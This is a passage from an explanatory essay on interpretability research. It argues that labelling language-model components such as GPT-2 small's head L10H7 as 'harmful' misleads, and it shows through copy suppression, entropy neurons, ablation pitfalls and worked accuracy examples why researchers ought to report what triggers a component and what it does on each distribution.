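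Someone who saw only the ranking might conclude that GPT-2 small would be better off without the two negative heads. Wang and colleagues were more careful, and speculated that the heads help the model hedge. A language model's loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so confident mistakes are very costly. Suppose a model chooses between two names and gives its favourite 99%. If another component lowers that to 90%, the average loss changes as follows:

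| Probability given to the favourite | Average loss if it is right 90% of the time | Average loss if it is right 99.3% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Hedging helps if the model's preferred answer is right less than about 96% of the time. On the sentences in the 2022 study, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A component that hedges could therefore look harmful on those sentences but still be useful on text where the model makes more mistakes.

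*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines what L10H7 does on OpenWebText, a public reproduction of GPT-2's training text, and finds that the head mainly suppresses copying. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that token's logit. For example, the earlier layers continue "All's fair in love and" with "love", and suppressing "love" makes "war" more likely. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head lowers the logit of a second "Adobe", and the right continuation is "passwords".

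They supported this account with several kinds of evidence. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, and 80% of the sample met their criteria for copy suppression. The weights also fit the account. For 84.7% of the tokens in the model's vocabulary, attending to the token puts it among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. Finally, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and compared the result with removing its direct effect on the output altogether:

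effect explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(whole direct effect removed)

D is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the intact model. The result was 76.9%, so D was 23.1% as large when only copy suppression was kept as when the head's whole effect was removed. The 76.9% is a share of the head's effect on the probabilities, not of the predictions it improves. On OpenWebText as a whole, the head lowers the loss.

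Copy suppression also explains the original finding. The Name Mover Heads predict "Mary", which has already appeared in the sentence, so L10H7 lowers its logit just as it lowers the logit of a second "Adobe", though not enough to change the model's top prediction. McDougall and colleagues also found that, on repeated sequences of random tokens, L10H7 opposed the repetition more strongly than any other head in the model. L10H7 had seemed to work against the right name because, in the task's sentences, the copied token is the right answer.

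Whether L10H7 is useful depends on the text and the score. It is useful on OpenWebText when the score is the model's loss, and harmful on the name sentences when the score is the difference between two logits. "Copy suppression" is a better name than "negative" because it describes what triggers the head and what the head then does, which are the same in both cases.

Reading the sign as a fault can also lead researchers to leave components out of a circuit. Wang and colleagues compared their full circuit with a simpler one that omitted the negative heads and some backup heads. The simpler circuit's average score was only 0.1 away from the whole model's 3.56, while the full circuit's was 0.46 away. But the simpler circuit was much worse at predicting what happened to the model when they removed further heads. So a method that keeps whatever raises the score could produce a circuit that scores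 very well but misrepresents how the model works.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues found single neurons that reduce confidence in a different way (*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, 2024). These "entropy neurons" write in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. This increases the overall size of the model's internal activity, so the final normalisation step, which rescales that activity to a standard size, shrinks everything else. The logits then move closer together, usually without changing order. A search that measures only direct contributions to the logits would miss these neurons.

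One entropy neuron in GPT-2 small slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents much larger losses when it is confidently wrong, so whether the neuron appears to help or hurt depends on which predictions a researcher examines. Stolfo and colleagues also gave the model passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat, and kept the neuron's activation from rising above its average on the first copy. The entropy, or spread, of the model's predictions during the repeat fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been greatly reducing the model's confidence.

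The reason copy suppression develops is less clear. McDougall and colleagues suggest that it might reduce overconfidence, correct naive copying by earlier heads, or counteract a side effect of using the same weights to read and write tokens. They found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker ones in Pythia, a family of open language models, but did not work out their mechanism in detail. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes suppressing heads in small networks that sort lists. These heads work in parallel with the copying heads and cannot respond to their output, so they are unlikely to be correcting an earlier head's error. They seem to make small adjustments to the copying heads' results.

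Researchers still sometimes name components by whether they help or hurt performance. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) studies CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. It calls heads "detrimental" if the network retrieves the right match more often without them, and removing one such head improved average recall by up to 1.2%. This is useful for retrieving pictures, but it doesn't show what the heads do or whether they help with other tasks.

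### Searching only among failures

Researchers who want to explain errors naturally begin by collecting some. Take a network that answers 1,000 prompts by following a cue that is right in 900 of them. If someone removes the component that detects the cue, the network falls back on other information and gets 70% of each group right:

| Prompts | Right answers with the component | Right answers without it |
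|---|---|---|
| 900 where the cue is right | 900 | 630 |
| 100 where the cue is wrong | 0 | 70 |
| All 1,000 | 900 | 700 |

A researcher who tested only the 100 failures would see accuracy rise from 0% to 70% and might report a successful repair, even though accuracy on all 1,000 prompts falls from 90% to 70%. The researcher chose those 100 prompts because the network got them wrong, so accuracy on them starts at 0% and no change to the network could lower it. Similarly, no change could raise accuracy on the 900 successes, because it starts at 100%.

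The general rule is simple. Let v be the cue's validity (how often it is right) and a the network's accuracy without the component. With the component, the network is right exactly when the cue is, so its accuracy is v. Without it, accuracy is v·a + (1 − v)·a, which equals a. The component therefore helps when:

v > a

In the example, v is 0.9 and a is 0.7. If the cue were right in only 600 of the 1,000 prompts, the same component would lower accuracy from 70% to 60%.

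Prompts on which the cue is wrong may also be harder in other ways. If accuracy without the component is a₁ where the cue is right and a₂ where it is wrong, the component helps when:

v > a₂ / (1 − a₁ + a₂)

With a₁ = 0.8 and a₂ = 0.4, the cue must be right on more than two thirds of the prompts. Both versions assume the network always follows the cue when it can. If the network follows the cue only sometimes, researchers have to measure the network's accuracy on each group with and without the component.

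A component that made a network follow the word-overlap rule would therefore help on MNLI's overlap pairs unless the network could get more than about 89% of them right without it. On HANS, it would lower accuracy if the network could do better than guessing without it.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) compares GPT-2 small's failures on the name task with its successes, which is safer than looking at failures alone. It reports that the model got 79.7% of prompts right, compared with the 99.3% reported by Wang and colleagues. Scoring may explain the difference. A model that continues "John gave a drink to" with "the" fails if the right name must be its top prediction, but passes if "Mary" only has to be more likely than "John" and is. A search among failures could therefore begin with about one prompt in five or fewer than one in a hundred, depending on the scoring rule.

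Even comparing failures with successes can implicate the wrong component, because a component may be more active during failures without causing them. In one text that Stolfo and colleagues examined, GPT-2 small confidently predicted the wrong ending for a word that began with "Mes". The entropy neuron was active there, and it reduced the loss by making the model less confident. Someone looking for activity that accompanies errors could easily have concluded that the neuron caused this one.

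### Blaming a component for a missing check

Ablation tests only the components a network has. If an error happens because the network lacks a component that would have corrected it, researchers using ablation can still attribute the error to a component that is present.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found an example by studying Pythia models at different points in training. Early in training, the models prefer the wrong name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. After 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name only 31.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between the two names. It later learned to choose the right one nearly every time. Its loss on ordinary text fell steadily throughout this period, so the model was getting worse at this task while improving overall. Nine other training runs showed the same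 dip in accuracy.

Dahiya and Blondin identified a set of heads that copied the repeated name to the output. When they replaced each head's contribution with its average on sentences without a repeated name, the preference for the wrong name weakened. When they changed what these heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, the heads' output moved towards the substituted name. This is good evidence that the heads copied names and that the copying caused errors.

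But the finished model also has a head that suppresses the repeated name. After 2,000 steps, this head was directing only 0.9% of its attention to the name's second mention, compared with 93% at the end of training. Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. The results for three sizes of model, measured by the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated one, were:

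| Parameters | Gain from replacing the copying heads' output | Gain from adding the mature suppressing head | Accuracy with the added head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.80 | 1.60 | 68.7% |
| 410 million | 0.29 | 2.58 | 89.3% |
| 1 billion | 0.38 | 1.53 | 81.0% |

Adding the missing head helped more than removing the copying in every case, though the comparison is rough because Dahiya and Blondin tested the copying heads on a separate set of sentences. The early errors depended on both copying and the lack of suppression. An ablation study of the early model could have found only the copying heads, because the suppressing head was not yet suppressing anything. The added head closed 35% to 68% of the gap between the early and finished models, so other changes during training must have mattered too.

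They also replaced the early model's internal activity at the repeated name's second mention, which raised the average logit difference from −0.75 to +0.20. The same replacement in the finished model lowered it from +3.79 to −0.33. Random numbers of a similar overall size had almost the same effects, so the changes came from losing the original information. Information about the second mention was harmful early in training and essential later, when the model had components that could use it.

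Dahiya and Blondin found similar reversals in two training runs of GPT-2 and in OLMo, another open language model, though the early effect in OLMo was small. They also found one on a different task, in which a model continues "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17" with a number greater than 23. Their detailed account of copying and suppression covers only the three Pythia models in the table. They don't know why copying develops first, but suppression may become useful only once there is something to suppress.

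Trained models can also fail because a useful circuit stays inactive. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) located an arithmetic circuit using problems written in numbers, then measured whether models used it for problems written in words. Models that did not use the circuit almost always failed on the verbal problems, while those that did sometimes succeeded. If the inactive circuit was the main cause of the failures, researchers would not find that cause by removing components that were active during them.

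### Treating removal as the repair

Even when a component does contribute to an error, removing it may not be the best repair. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, show why with a very small attention model that learns two equally common tasks. Both tasks include an input U, which is +1 or −1. The right answer ignores U on task A but includes a·U on task B. If the model gives U the same weight t on both tasks and gets everything else right, its squared error is t² on A and (a − t)² on B. The average is lowest at t = a/2, which is a compromise between the two tasks. With a = 2, the errors are:

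| Weight on U | Error on A | Error on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on both tasks (after training) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 on both tasks (head removed) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 on A, 2 on B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nguyen and colleagues prove that training can concentrate the weight on U in one head. Removing that head then improves performance on task A and worsens it on task B, even though training had already reached the best solution available to the model. Removal reduces the overall error only if more than three quarters of the inputs come from task A. A network that could detect which task an input came from would do better still by keeping the head and using U only on B, as in the last row.

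Removing one component may also change what others do. When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Mover Heads, the average logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of this compensation to the two negative heads, which had much less to suppress once nothing was copying the right name to the output. Similarly, removing L10H7 makes L11H10 suppress more. The result of a removal therefore reflects both what the component did and how the rest of the network responds, so a small change in the score is weak evidence that the component was unimportant.

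Nguyen and colleagues also cite Hase and others (2023), who found that a standard method for locating facts in a language model did not identify the best layers to edit when changing those facts. Knowing where a model computes an answer may therefore be of little help in choosing where to edit the model.

It may also be unclear what the repaired network should do. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports on 180 small transformers that could respond more hierarchically or more linearly to inputs unlike their training data. Ablating "sign-matching" heads made models more hierarchical, while ablating "violation-detecting" heads made them more linear.

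### Reporting the trigger, the effect and the accuracy

Researchers can avoid most of these mistakes by first stating what triggers a component and what effect it has, and only then reporting how it changes performance on each distribution they tested. For L10H7, the trigger is that earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, and the effect is to lower that token's logit. The rest of the report could be a table:

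| Inputs | Score | What L10H7 does to the score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | Loss on the next token | Improves it |
| Sentences with one repeated name | Logit of the right name minus the repeated name | Worsens it |
| Repeated random tokens | Logit of the token that continues the repetition | Worsens it |

This report would also help readers judge how far to trust the account, since copy suppression explains about 77% of the head's direct effect on OpenWebText. A report on a possible repair should also compare removing the component with other changes, such as adding a check.

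*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) separates an effect from its value in a similar way, using two measurements:

influence = (z₊ − z₋) / 2δ

importance = m − m′

To measure a head's influence, the researchers push its output by δ in one direction and then in the other, and record the responses z₊ and z₋ at a later point in the network. To measure its importance, they compute m, the logit of the correct answer minus that of the alternative, and m′, the same difference after they replace the head's output with its average. Only the importance depends on which answer is correct.

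For example, suppose δ is 2 and the two responses are +3 and −1, so the influence is 1. If replacing the head's output reduces the correct answer's lead from 5 to 4, the importance is also 1. If we then swap the answer key so that the alternative is correct, the same replacement changes the lead from −5 to −4, and the importance becomes −1. The influence is still 1 because the network hasn't changed.

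Some recent circuit studies report results for several distributions. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) took a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects and tested it on other sentence templates, natural sentences and 36 new pairs of verb forms. The circuit controlled agreement in most of these cases, but not when an extra adverb came before the verb. Transferring activity from other templates into the simplest one also worked, but the reverse did not. Reporting exceptions like these helps readers see where the description of the mechanism is incomplete.

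Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different do different things. In their task, a model has to continue a sequence of tokens that appeared earlier in the prompt. They ran an automated search separately on tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and on a mixed sample. Repeating each search three times in five Pythia models gave 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but this may not mean that the models use separate mechanisms, because connections found for only one band also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

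Someone who found only the circuit for rare tokens could easily have called it a "rare-token mechanism". Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing each circuit on every condition before concluding that two mechanisms differ. To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two separate rules. In the six models where direct ablation had shown that the rules used different components, the method found different circuits that also behaved differently. However, the tests can miss very small differences and did not cover specialisation among features inside a single component.

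They also found that the way researchers test a circuit can hide its failures. As a shortcut, researchers often keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including connections the search rejected. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### When one known distribution is enough

An engineer may not need a report this detailed if the company knows what its users will ask and which answers they want. "Harmful" can then mean "harmful for these users", and the company can remove whatever fits that description. Nguyen and colleagues provide good evidence for this approach. They searched three language models, each with about three billion parameters, for sets of up to three attention heads whose removal would improve performance on a particular task. They chose the heads using one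 set of questions and tested the results on another. Accuracy rose for all twelve combinations of model and task that they report. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where the accuracy of one model, SmolLM3, rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. The other gains ranged from 1.3 to 6.3 points.

A company that uses SmolLM3 only for sums like these should probably remove the heads, whether or not they are bad in some deeper sense and even if nobody knows how they work. The test questions were new, so the gain from removing them is not just a result of choosing heads that happened to suit the first set. The label "harmful" is accurate here as long as it is understood to mean "harmful to SmolLM3 on this kind of arithmetic".

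The label "harmful" is less useful if the mix of inputs might change. Suppose the cue in the earlier example is right on 65% of a company's prompts and the network gets 70% right without it. Removing the component then raises accuracy by 5 points. If the cue later becomes right on 75% of the prompts, the removal lowers accuracy by 5 points. The engineer needs to know the cue's accuracy and the network's accuracy without it to tell how much the inputs can change before the removal does more harm than good, and the label includes neither. The label can also become outdated when the network changes, as it would have for the information about repeated names in the Pythia models.

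Describing the mechanism can help engineers predict failures on new inputs. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small identifies the right name partly by detecting which name is repeated, so they predicted that it would make more errors if both names appeared twice. They added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives someone a bottle of milk. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the error rate was 0.4%, so the longer text did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing about the circuit, but an engineer who knew only that the circuit was "good" at the original task would have had no particular reason to look for them.
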